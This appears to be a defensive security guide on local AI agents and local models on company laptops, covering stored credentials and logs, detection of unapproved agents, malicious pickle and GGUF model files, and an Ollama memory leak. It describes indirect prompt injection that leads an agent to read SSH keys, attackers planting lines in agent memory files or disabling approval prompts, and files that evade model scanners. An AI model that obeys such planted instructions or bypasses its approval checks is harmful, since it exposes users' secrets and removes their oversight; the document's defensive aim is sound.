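# Protecting AI agents and local models on employee computers: altered model files, cached embeddings, stolen credentials and hijacked processes

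## Local AI agents, the files they keep and the tools that watch them

A local AI agent is a program on an employee's computer in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out with the employee's permissions. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the most familiar kind, read a project's files, edit them, run commands and check the results. Desktop assistants such as Claude Desktop do similar work for people who don't program. Some employees also run the language model itself on their laptop, through a program such as Ollama. Security teams call a managed laptop or desktop an endpoint. They monitor it with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do, raises alerts and can block activity. Agents make that job harder because they leave confidential text and access keys on disk, and because their ordinary work can look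 a lot like an intruder's.

In Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), 49.5% of developers used an AI coding assistant in December 2025, 60.5% in May 2026 and 55.5% in June. Cyberhaven sells data-security software and counted its own customers' staff, so usage elsewhere may differ. The coding-assistant category also includes tools such as GitHub Copilot, which some people probably use only to complete lines of code. The company counted 43.2% more users of desktop AI applications in June 2026 than in January, and all of the growth came from Claude Desktop.

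### How an agent works

A language model by itself produces only text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, acts on that text. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

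Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. One request can lead to dozens of steps, and each command starts a process on the laptop. Anthropic says the agent can run "any command you could run" in the terminal.

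Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, call a program an agent if it uses a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Those tools might include a shell (the program that executes typed commands), the file system or a browser. Both a commercial product and a home-made Python script of a few dozen lines can fit this definition, but the script has no installer for a company's software inventory to find.

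The model can run on a provider's servers or on the laptop. With a remote model, the harness sends the conversation, including the contents of files it has read, over an encrypted connection to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. With a local model, a program called a local runtime loads a model file from disk and answers requests on a port, a numbered address where a program accepts connections. Switching between the two is easy. Canale and Soulis note that a single environment variable redirects most agents, and Ollama documents how to run Claude Code on a model that Ollama serves.

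The choice between a remote and a local model changes the risks a defender faces. With a remote model, company text leaves the laptop, and the laptop normally holds a token, a secret string that gives whoever has it access to the provider's service. A local model can avoid both, but an attacker can tamper with its model file, and network monitoring won't show any traffic to a provider. In both cases the tools run on the laptop with the user's rights, so a hijacked agent can do much the same local damage. A local runtime doesn't guarantee that prompts stay on the machine. Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, and its *FAQ* gives the setting that turns them off.

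Agents get more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through this protocol, for example to query a database, read a ticket system or control a browser. Many MCP servers are small programs that the agent starts as child processes on the laptop. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in the protocol's documentation that such a server "runs with your user account permissions". Other servers run remotely, and the laptop may hold a token for each one.

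### What lies on one laptop

This example uses an invented developer who has a Windows laptop, no administrator rights, and three installed programs: Claude Code with a remote model, Ollama for offline work, and AnythingLLM, a desktop program for asking questions about a collection of documents. AnythingLLM stores an embedding of each piece of text, a list of numbers that represents what the text means, so that it can search by meaning. The table below lists the assets on the laptop after a few weeks. Paths start from the user's profile folder, and "the user's programs" means any program running under that account. The table omits administrators because they can read and change everything in it.

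| Asset | Where it lies | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | `.ollama\models`; AnythingLLM's `models` folder | The user's programs | The user's programs; before the download, the publisher |
| Embeddings and document text | `lancedb`, `vector-cache` and `documents` folders under `AppData\Roaming\anythingllm-desktop\storage` | The user's programs | The user's programs |
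| Session logs | `.claude\projects` | The user's programs | The user's programs, including the agent |
| Agent memory files | `CLAUDE.md` in the project; `MEMORY.md` under `.claude\projects` | The user's programs; for `CLAUDE.md`, also anyone with access to a shared repository | The same, if they can write to the repository |
| Configuration | `.claude\settings.json` and `.claude.json`; `.mcp.json` in the project | The user's programs; for `.mcp.json`, also anyone with access to a shared repository | The same, if they can write to the repository |
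| Tokens | `.claude\.credentials.json`; environment variables | The user's programs | The user's programs |
| Process memory | The running agent and runtime | The user's programs | The user's programs |
| Listening port | `127.0.0.1:11434` (Ollama) | Any program on the laptop, under any account | The same, through requests to the runtime |

File permissions are the main protection for the files that local AI agents keep. Anthropic says that in a version of Claude Desktop that works with other companies' model services, other standard accounts on the machine cannot read the app's data folder, but administrators can, and the app does not encrypt conversations. Full-disk encryption helps if a thief takes a laptop that is switched off, but it does not protect the files from a program on a running laptop.

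Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain-text session log, so if a tool reads a file of passwords, the passwords go into the log too. By default, it deletes these logs after 30 days but keeps the agent's saved memory. Each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of `MEMORY.md`, whichever comes first, so a sentence that an attacker plants near the top of that file will reach the model each time.

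On macOS, Claude Code stores its credentials in the Keychain, the system's encrypted store, but on Linux, and by default on Windows, it stores them in an unencrypted file. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* describes a Linux machine where that file also contained access tokens for several remote MCP servers. Netwrix examined 14 AI tools and found that they stored most of their credentials in plain-text files in predictable locations in the home directory.

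According to AnythingLLM's *General information*, the application stores the parsed text of uploaded documents in a folder beside the embeddings. Anyone who copies the whole storage folder therefore gets the text directly. An attacker needs to reconstruct the text from the embeddings only if the embeddings leak alone.

Memory holds less data than the disk, and its contents change quickly. By default, Ollama keeps a model loaded for five minutes after its last use. The agent's process holds the current conversation and its tokens. If a user saves a snapshot of that memory to diagnose a fault, the resulting file contains both, and Claude Code's automatic clean-up never deletes it.

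### Where an attacker starts

Some attackers start by publishing a file that the user downloads. At first they control only the contents of that file, so the harm they can do depends on how the user's software handles it. Pickle, a Python storage format, can execute code as it loads, and a package containing an MCP server is itself a program. Either may run the publisher's code with the user's rights, which would put every asset in the table within the attacker's reach. GGUF, the usual format for local models, should hold only data and a template that formats the conversation. However, the publisher of a GGUF file still decides what the model tends to write, and an agent acts on what the model writes.

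An attacker can target an agent without running a program on the laptop by hiding instructions in a web page, code repository or support ticket that the agent reads. The model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a ticket, after which the agent reads the user's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and makes a web request. The attacker can reach whatever the agent's tools can reach, within the limits of the permission mode. Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval before each file edit or shell command. Recent versions start instead in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. An attacker who can write to the repository can also change `CLAUDE.md` and `.mcp.json`, which arrive with the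 project.

Malware that runs as the user can reach nearly everything in the table. A typical example is an infostealer, which copies passwords, tokens and chosen files and sends them to an attacker. Desktop operating systems grant most rights to user accounts rather than to individual programs, so the malware has most of the same rights as the agent. It can read the session logs, copy the embeddings, take the tokens and send requests to the local port without involving the agent. It can also add a line to a memory file, or edit `settings.json` so that the agent stops asking before certain commands. The agent mostly makes the attack easier, because it keeps secrets in known places and provides a trusted process whose commands seem normal.

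The malware still faces a few barriers. It does not have administrator rights, and macOS may ask the user before the Keychain releases a secret to an unfamiliar program. On Linux, Ollama's standard installer keeps the models under a separate `ollama` account, so a program running as the user cannot overwrite the files directly.

A web page or another device on the same network starts with much less access, since it can only send requests to an open port. Ollama listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Another device can't connect unless someone changes that setting or opens a tunnel to the port. Little then stops the device from using Ollama's local API, which requires no authentication. A web page's scripts can reach the default address because they run in the user's browser, on the laptop itself. Ollama limits which sites' scripts may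 use the port, but a user who wants a browser extension to work with it has to expand the list. An attacker who gets through can query the models, delete them and use up the laptop's processing power. To read the user's files, the attacker would need a flaw in the runtime or access to a different port, such as one where an MCP server offers file tools.

### How endpoint detection and response works

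IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes a typical product as combining continuous data collection, real-time analysis, and automated response and isolation. TechTarget's article of the same title says the details vary greatly between products. Collection begins with a sensor, a program on the laptop that receives events from the operating system. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, records events of this kind. Canale and Soulis list separate Sysmon event types for process starts, network connections and, if the administrator enables it, lookups of internet names, including which process made each lookup.

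The software uses these events to build a process tree, which shows which program started which. According to *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), such a record contains the parent and child processes, the command line, the program's signer and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the program file. On the example laptop, one branch might run from the terminal to Claude Code, to PowerShell and then to the package installer `npm`.

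Behavioural rules look for suspicious patterns in this record, such as a document editor starting a shell. Editors seldom have a good reason to do that, so the rule can catch malware that no one has seen before. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes Falco, an open-source rule engine for Linux with about 100 default rules. The activities they cover include interactive shells, access to sensitive files, outbound connections and persistence, meaning changes that let a program survive a restart.

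When a rule matches, the software raises an alert, may collect more context from the laptop and can send the data to a central server for analysts to examine. It can also automatically stop the process or disconnect the laptop from the network. Alerts take time to review, and *After the Breach*, a 2024 paper on incident response, cites a finding that nearly 70% of organisations struggle to keep up with the volume.

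This scheme does not suit agents well. Canale and Soulis note that `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their scripts through a shell, which is also what a simple rule for spotting agents would look for. Agents routinely do such things at the user's request. Li and colleagues add that EDR records an agent writing a file but not the prompt that led to it. Underhill (2026), in *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot*, reports the view of Josh McCarthy of the security vendor Arms Cyber that local models can run without generating network traffic and that EDR looks for malicious behaviour rather than governing legitimate, signed runtimes. The claim about traffic is true of the model but not always of the agent, whose tools may still use the internet. A sensor can also detect a local runtime by its process and open port.

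Vendors have begun to add the missing context. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced that Microsoft Defender could identify more than 20 types of local agent, in preview, and block malicious activity in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Its alerts show the agent's session alongside the process tree. At Uber, Li and colleagues built a sensor that reads the agents' own session logs once an hour and has been deployed to more than 7,200 machines. Those logs contain the prompt and the model's stated reasoning, but they are also the plain-text files that malware running as the user can copy or alter.

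## Finding the agents and models on company machines

A defender starts with an inventory of the agents and models on each laptop and the people who use them. Nobody can check a model file without knowing that it exists, and a sensor that reads Claude Code's session logs cannot monitor an agent that does not write such logs.

Employees have always used some software without approval, which IT departments call shadow IT. Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make it grow much faster, because an agent can write scripts, install packages and start MCP servers. In their model, φ is the share of unapproved tools that are themselves agents, σ is the number of new tools each of these agents creates per month, and δ is the share of all unapproved tools that disappear per month. The number of unapproved tools grows exponentially when σφ > δ. Nobody has measured σ, so the model can't show that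 any company has reached that point. A company has to find unapproved tools before it can remove them and raise δ.

### Six places to look

Suppose the developer from the previous section has also written a short Python script that sends requests to a model and runs the commands it returns. The laptop now has Claude Code, Ollama, AnythingLLM and an agent with no product name.

A search can start with the lists of installed software. Windows records most installed programs, and code editors and package managers keep their own lists. All of these lists matter because the same tool can be installed in several ways. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis found Claude Code installed as two versions of an editor extension, an npm package and a launcher script. Installation records don't show whether anyone uses a tool, and an agent run as a Python script may not have a record at all.

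Configuration files add detail about the known agents, such as which MCP servers they can start and whether they ask before acting. The files are there even when the agent isn't running, and they can remain after it is uninstalled, so a `.ollama` folder doesn't prove that Ollama is still installed. Servers that a project declares in its own `.mcp.json` are easy to miss. For example, Agent Detector, the open-source Windows program that Canale and Soulis built, reads only the configuration files in the user's profile.

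The list of running processes shows what is active now, who started it and with what command. Claude Code appears under its own name, but the script appears only as `python.exe`. If the script finishes before the next scan, it drops off the list. Windows keeps traces of recently run programs, but these would also record only `python.exe`. A running process doesn't always mean that someone is using the application, because Claude Desktop and the Codex app each install a background service that runs even if nobody opens them.

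The most useful evidence about the script is its connection to a model service. Windows lists the process and remote address of each connection, but not the name of the service. Anthropic publishes address ranges that it reserves for its API, so a connection to one of those is easy to identify. For other providers, Agent Detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the addresses of names it has looked up. This is weaker evidence because many providers use a content-delivery network (CDN), whose addresses also serve unrelated sites. An agent can also reach its model through a relay, a server that forwards requests under another name.

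A local model makes no such connection, but its runtime usually listens on a port. Checking the default ports will miss a runtime that someone has moved to another port, and a program that loads the model into its own process may not open a port. Agent Detector looks for the code libraries that such programs load, which helps if the library has a familiar name.

Model files stay on the disk, so a scan can find them even when no model is running. Searching for names ending in `.gguf` will miss Ollama's models, because Ollama names the files after their hashes. A scan can instead look for files that begin with the four letters "GGUF", as all files in that format do. Finding a model file doesn't show who used it. An ordinary scan of Windows folders also misses files inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2), which runs Linux in a virtual machine on the laptop.

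### Behavioural twins

The script leaves only two clear signs, a connection and a shell. Canale and Soulis argue that a rule that looks for this combination and ignores names can't separate agents from ordinary software, though it would catch agents that no catalog lists.

A detector can observe a program p's behaviour, β(p), and its identity, ι(p). Behaviour includes the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections. Identity includes the names of the software, its publisher and the remote service. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. For example, an agent that polls a model service and passes commands to a shell becomes an ordinary automation script with exactly the same behaviour if it polls a package index instead.

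Let f be a detector that uses only β. If a is the agent and b is its twin, then β(a) = β(b), so f(a) = f(b). The detector must either flag both, which is a false alarm on b, or flag neither, which misses a.

The proof is trivial, as the paper acknowledges. The number of programs that are nearly twins of agents matters more in practice, and a developer's laptop has plenty, including `npm install`. Still, real build tools aren't exact twins of real agents, so a better behavioural detector might tell them apart by the way a model's answer arrives in small pieces, or by the short gap between the end of an answer and the next command. The study tested only simple rules about processes and connections, so it doesn't rule this out.

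Agent Detector combines the two kinds of evidence. Its main rule for unknown agents flags a process that connects to a model service and has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes. It recognises services and products using a catalog of 39 tool signatures and 184 service entries, including 50 for model providers, 25 for aggregators that resell many models through one service, and 7 for known relays. The catalog needs constant maintenance. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges, and another wrongly reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent because a different Copilot product had started to use the same folder.

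### How the detector performed

The researchers tested the detector on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. Most of the agents polled a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. The AI components were a process that loaded a model library, an MCP server running on its own, and a script that called a model but had no tools. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a loop of `git` commands that had inherited a setting for a model service.

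They ran everything five times with standard user rights and compared Agent Detector with three simple alternatives. A program counts as flagged in the table if the detector flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
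| Any process with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Outside the planned tests, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer on the same laptop.

I would not read much into the perfect score for Agent Detector.

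The detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and it caught 11 of the 12 when the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights. They had also corrected the detector after it failed on five of these same programs. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 74% to 100%. The tests clearly show that the two behavioural rules don't distinguish an agent from its twin, but knowing the remote service does.

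### What an hourly scan misses

The tests also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while Agent Detector normally runs once an hour. That difference matters most for providers behind a CDN, because the DNS cache holds their names for only one to five minutes. Canale and Soulis kept connections to four such providers open for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. No scan could identify a connection after 295 seconds, although all were still open. For OpenAI the limit was 55 seconds in one repetition and ten in another, and in a third no scan identified the connection. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open.

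Scans can miss agents that connect only now and then. The researchers ran one that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals.

If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, eight scans would detect it at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)^8, or about 96%. The measured detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%, which gives a range of 88% to nearly 100% for eight scans.

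The scans may not be independent, because both they and the agent can run on regular schedules. This happened in the main tests, where the scans came at almost the same moments in every run. The detector caught this agent in three of the five runs with standard rights and in none of the five with administrator rights. The result depended on whether the last scan started before the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the run. A scheduled agent on a laptop could similarly run between hourly scans every time. In the extreme case, all eight scans catch the agent or all eight miss it, and the chance of catching it stays at one in three. Scanning at random times would mostly fix this.

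Random timing won't help if the agent seldom runs. If someone uses it for two hours a day, only about two scans can catch it. With a one-in-three chance per scan, the probability of detection is only 56% (1 − (2/3)^2). If the provider is behind a CDN, a connection alone doesn't count as a detection, so the scan must also find a shell running at that instant. Only 4 of the 40 scans found one. At that rate, eight independent scans would catch the agent 57% of the time.

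The scan misses some agents however often it runs. Agent Detector missed the agent inside WSL 2, whose processes and connections don't appear in the Windows lists. It also missed an agent whose code contained the address of an unknown relay. The detector can report a relay as a candidate if the relay's address is in a setting it reads, but there was no such setting in this case.

Continuous recording by Sysmon or EDR would help detect short-lived agents, because a rule could flag a process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. The study didn't test this approach, and it produces much more data than an hourly scan.

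### Discovery in commercial products

Microsoft announced in late October that Microsoft Defender's discovery of local agents was out of preview (*Now generally available*, 2026). The change applies to Windows and macOS, while discovery inside WSL remains in preview, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The number of agent types covered grew from just over 20 in June to 60 in October (Cornelißen, *Microsoft*, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) gives the planned total as 65.

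Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. In an example from Microsoft's June documentation, Claude Code running in 15 project folders for the same user appears once. Each entry can show the agent's version, process, user and MCP servers, and whether the agent automatically approves its actions. Discovery didn't raise alerts by itself in the June version, but Shteinberg notes that a security team can write a rule to raise one, for example when a new agent with a risky configuration appears on an administrator's laptop. Blocking is a separate function, which Microsoft's *defender news* lists as generally available on Windows.

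Not every company can use the discovery function. The June prerequisites in Microsoft's documentation include a Plan 2 licence and Defender Antivirus in active mode. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) points out that customers who rely on another company's EDR are excluded.

Bitdefender's equivalent covers Windows. According to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), a promotional article from October, the product recognises more than 50 agents and more than 70,000 skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. It also lists local runtimes, MCP servers and AI services that employees use in a browser. The article presents it as a current product rather than a preview. It collects this information during its risk scan and doesn't inspect prompts, credentials or model weights, so it can report a local runtime but can't detect whether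 someone has altered the model.

These totals count the products each vendor recognises, not how reliably it finds them, and they give little information about home-made agents. Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in Microsoft's documentation for detecting an agent that isn't a product, so Defender's list would probably omit the developer's Python script. AnythingLLM wasn't on the June list either, although Microsoft may have added it since.

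### Testing the inventory with planted agents

A defender can find out what an inventory misses by putting known agents on a few test laptops and checking which ones appear in it. The synthetic agents from the study are a good template. They use an invalid key, so the provider rejects each request, and the test sends no company data and costs nothing. Testing commercial discovery tools also requires real, unmodified products, because a synthetic script won't match a product signature.

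The planted test set should include difficult cases. One script could call a provider that has its own address range, another could call a provider behind a CDN, and a third could call a test relay that isn't in the catalog. Other scripts could run inside WSL 2 or exit after five seconds. For local models, the tester could move Ollama to a different port and put a GGUF file in an unusual folder. The set should also include a program that behaves like an agent but isn't one, because an inventory that lists it as an agent will also mislabel a lot of ordinary developer work.

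The tester should write down what is on each laptop before looking at the results. Canale and Soulis used a separate script to list the real AI tools on their workstation, and Agent Detector's results matched the script's on all nine entries, including one tool that it was supposed to report as absent. But the script read the same kinds of records as the detector, so both could have missed the same tool. A tester who plants the agents already knows which ones the detector should find and doesn't need a script to list them.

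The agents should start at random times and run over several normal working days, so that the test includes expired DNS entries and missed scans. The way they start can also affect the results. The researchers used an AI coding agent to run their tests, and Agent Detector at first attributed a planted MCP server to that coding agent. The researchers fixed this by starting each test through a short-lived launcher, which left the planted program with no running parent.

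Switching off the detector on one laptop is also a useful test. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so a missing summary should prompt someone to check the machine. Results are best kept separate for each kind of agent, because the average can be high even if the inventory never finds anything in WSL 2. Small tests leave a lot of doubt, because an inventory that finds all 12 planted agents could still miss about one in four in general.

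## Stopping model files that attack the software loading them

A model file listed in an inventory may still be unsafe to open. Loading a malicious file can harm a laptop before anyone uses the model, because the loading program has to interpret whatever the publisher put in the file. Some formats allow a file to contain instructions, which the loader carries out. Others allow only data, but the data can include false sizes, and a loader that doesn't check them may read the wrong part of memory.

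### How a pickle file runs code

A model in Python is an object with many nested parts, so a loader has to rebuild those parts as well as read the numbers. Pickle stores a sequence of short instructions for doing this. A small interpreter in Python, called the pickle machine, carries them out in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, and the instructions add items to the top or remove them. The item on top at the end is the finished model.

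Most of the instructions only build numbers, text and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds that matter for security. An import instruction fetches a Python function or class by name. An invoke instruction calls it with arguments from the stack. An alter instruction changes an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a table.

Harmless models use these instructions too. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps its tensors (arrays of numbers, such as one layer's weights) in a separate file. When someone saves a model, Python writes the name of the library's file-reading function into the pickle, along with the name of the weights file. When someone loads the model, the pickle machine imports that function, calls it and puts the result into the model.

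An attacker can put a different function in the same place, usually `os.system`, a standard Python function that runs a shell command. The file imports the function, puts a command on the stack and calls the function with it. Python then runs the command with the user's rights while it is still loading the model. The rest of the file can hold a working model, so the user may not notice the attack. According to Kellas and colleagues, malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, have stolen credentials, collected details of the computer and opened remote shells.

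Alter instructions allow a less direct attack. Python keeps a table through which a pickle file can refer to a function by number instead of by name. Qin and colleagues built two test files that change this table so that a number refers to `os.system`, then use that number. A scanner that only checks names can miss this. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, read both files and flagged neither. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged them only because they used an unfamiliar part of Python.

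Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but their sample included older repositories and they identified formats by file extension. The two figures therefore don't show how fast pickle use is declining, though new publishers probably choose other formats more often.

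On the example laptop, the models in Ollama are GGUF files. Pickle becomes a risk when the developer writes a Python script that downloads a model and loads it with a library such as PyTorch.

### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the model's weights, so the loader can copy numbers into memory without having to call any function named in the file. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format and that people generally consider it secure. GGUF also stores settings and usually a chat template, but it too has no equivalent of pickle's import instruction.

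A file without code can still be unsafe to load, depending on what the loader does with the data. Keras, another machine-learning library, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format, and its loader builds objects from that description. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examines loaders that advertise security features and can restore a complete model. It reports six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, including flaws in Keras's "safe mode".

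Safetensors avoids much of this because its loader does so little. However, the code defining the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. Using an established library already on the laptop adds no new risk, but if the code is a Python script in the same repository as the weights, the user is still running the publisher's code.

The chat template in a GGUF file is a small program, so it also needs care. CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described how SGLang, a program for serving models, processed the template from a model file without a sandbox. This let a malicious template run code on the machine. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. A template can also change the model's answers without attacking the loader, which the next section covers.

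### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader lets a pickle file import only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has one, the weights-only unpickler, and has used it by default since version 2.6. It stops the simple `os.system` attack because that function isn't on the list.

The restricted loader also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would reject. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers turn the protection off in response. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function, so its users load files without restrictions even if they never change the setting.

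PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, analyses each library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, then allows only those. It blocked all 84 files in the team's malicious set, although Qin and colleagues later found that one of them was harmless. It failed to load 51 of 252 benign models (20.2%), including 36 of 51 YOLO models, which detect objects in images. A company that uses a lot of image models would often run into these failures, which would give its developers a reason to switch PickleBall off.

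### What scanners catch and miss

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it and reports what looks dangerous. It doesn't block anything by itself, so it causes fewer compatibility problems, but someone has to deal with the alerts.

Most scanners judge an import by its name. This works for `os.system`, but many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. YOLO models use it to rebuild their detection code, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their collection that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

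DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tracks how a file uses a function after importing it. It uses the normal library, such as PyTorch, to find the pickle instructions inside the file, so it examines the same instructions that would run on loading. It then steps through them without running the risky ones, replacing each real result with a placeholder that records where the value came from and how the file used it. DITTO drops the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like ordinary rebuilding of a model or an attack. For one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 steps to two: importing a function that executes text as code, and running it on text from the file.

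The researchers compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files read | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
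| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 |

PickleScan's zero misses slightly overstate its performance. The malicious set includes seven files with unusual packaging that none of the three older scanners could read, and the benchmark doesn't count them as misses. PyTorch or another library can still open these files, so a user who takes the lack of a result to mean a file is safe would load them.

DITTO's impressive result depends on which language model it uses. When the researchers replaced the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were simple demonstrations that ran a harmless command, so the smaller model may have classified them by the damage they did rather than the method they used. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO classified every file correctly. A company that changes the model should repeat the tests. The language model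 also reads text that an attacker wrote, which could include instructions to ignore the attack. DITTO caught the attack in a preliminary test of this, but one test isn't much evidence.

A benchmark of known attacks can't show how well a scanner will detect an attack designed to get past it. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, zero misses out of 92 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. The researchers built nine of the 92 files themselves to demonstrate weaknesses in other scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a new attack with a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners that also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. Qin and colleagues don't list that paper among the sources of their malicious files.

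### False alarms when malicious files are rare

In an initial study, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 benign files (25.1%). This false-positive rate matters most when nearly all files are harmless.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 pickle files, 10 of which are malicious. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 25.1% raises about 2,507 false alarms, while one with a rate of 0.7% raises about 70. If both scanners catch all 10 malicious files, about one alert in 250 is real with the first scanner and one in eight with the second. At ten minutes per alert, the reviews take roughly 420 hours with the first scanner and 13 hours with the second.

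Even DITTO's alerts would mostly be wrong in this example. On the benchmark, about 92 of its 99 alerts were right, but almost 9% of the benchmark files were malicious. With only one malicious file among 10,000 files, the company would have about 70 false alarms to review.

The 25.1% figure may not apply to an ordinary set of downloads because the 706 files weren't a random sample. They consisted of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and the 21 it had labelled unsafe. The number of alerts also depends on which warnings a company acts on. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, Hugging Face labelled 21 "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution", so a company that reviews every caution would have to look at about a third of the files.

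### How a GGUF file could leak Ollama's memory

A GGUF file starts with a header that gives the shape and position of each tensor. The loader uses these to calculate how many bytes to read. If the header contains false values and the loader doesn't check them against the actual length of the file, the loader can read past the end of the data.

Ollama versions before 0.17.1 had this flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Cyera, the security company that found it, named it Bleeding Llama. The leak occurred during quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights with less precision.

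For example, a header might describe a tensor of a million two-byte numbers, or 2 megabytes, in a file that holds only 2 kilobytes of data. Ollama put the 2 kilobytes in a memory buffer and then read 2 megabytes from that point, so everything after the first 2 kilobytes came from whatever else Ollama had in memory. Go, the language Ollama uses, normally prevents such reads, but The Hacker News reports that this code used a package that bypasses the check.

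Ollama then wrote what it had read into the new model. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes an attack with three network requests, none of which required a password. The attacker uploaded the file, told Ollama to create a model from it, and then had the new model uploaded to a server the attacker controlled. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, the leaked memory could include API keys, environment variables, system prompts and other users' conversations. If a coding agent used Ollama to run its model, the files and command results it sent could leak too.

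Old conversations may be at risk as well as current ones. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) ran 12 users' sessions one after another in a single local model server, then searched the server's memory and recovered text from 11 of the 12 users. They didn't test the Ollama leak, but their result suggests that a program's memory can hold far more than the request it is working on.

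The same researchers also tested a GGUF parser, the code that reads the file's structure. They ran it more than 12 million times on altered files over 24 hours and found no crashes or memory errors, and the parser accepted no malformed files. This is good evidence that the parser safely handles the kinds of files they tried, but the test didn't cover other code that later uses numbers from the file, such as Ollama's conversion step.

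### Two reports and one confirmed fix

Ollama fixed CVE-2026-7482 in version 0.17.1, released on 25 February 2026. The new version compares the declared size with the actual data before converting anything. NewMaxx (2026) points out in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that the release notes didn't mention a security fix. Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May, so for more than two months users had little reason to treat the update as urgent.

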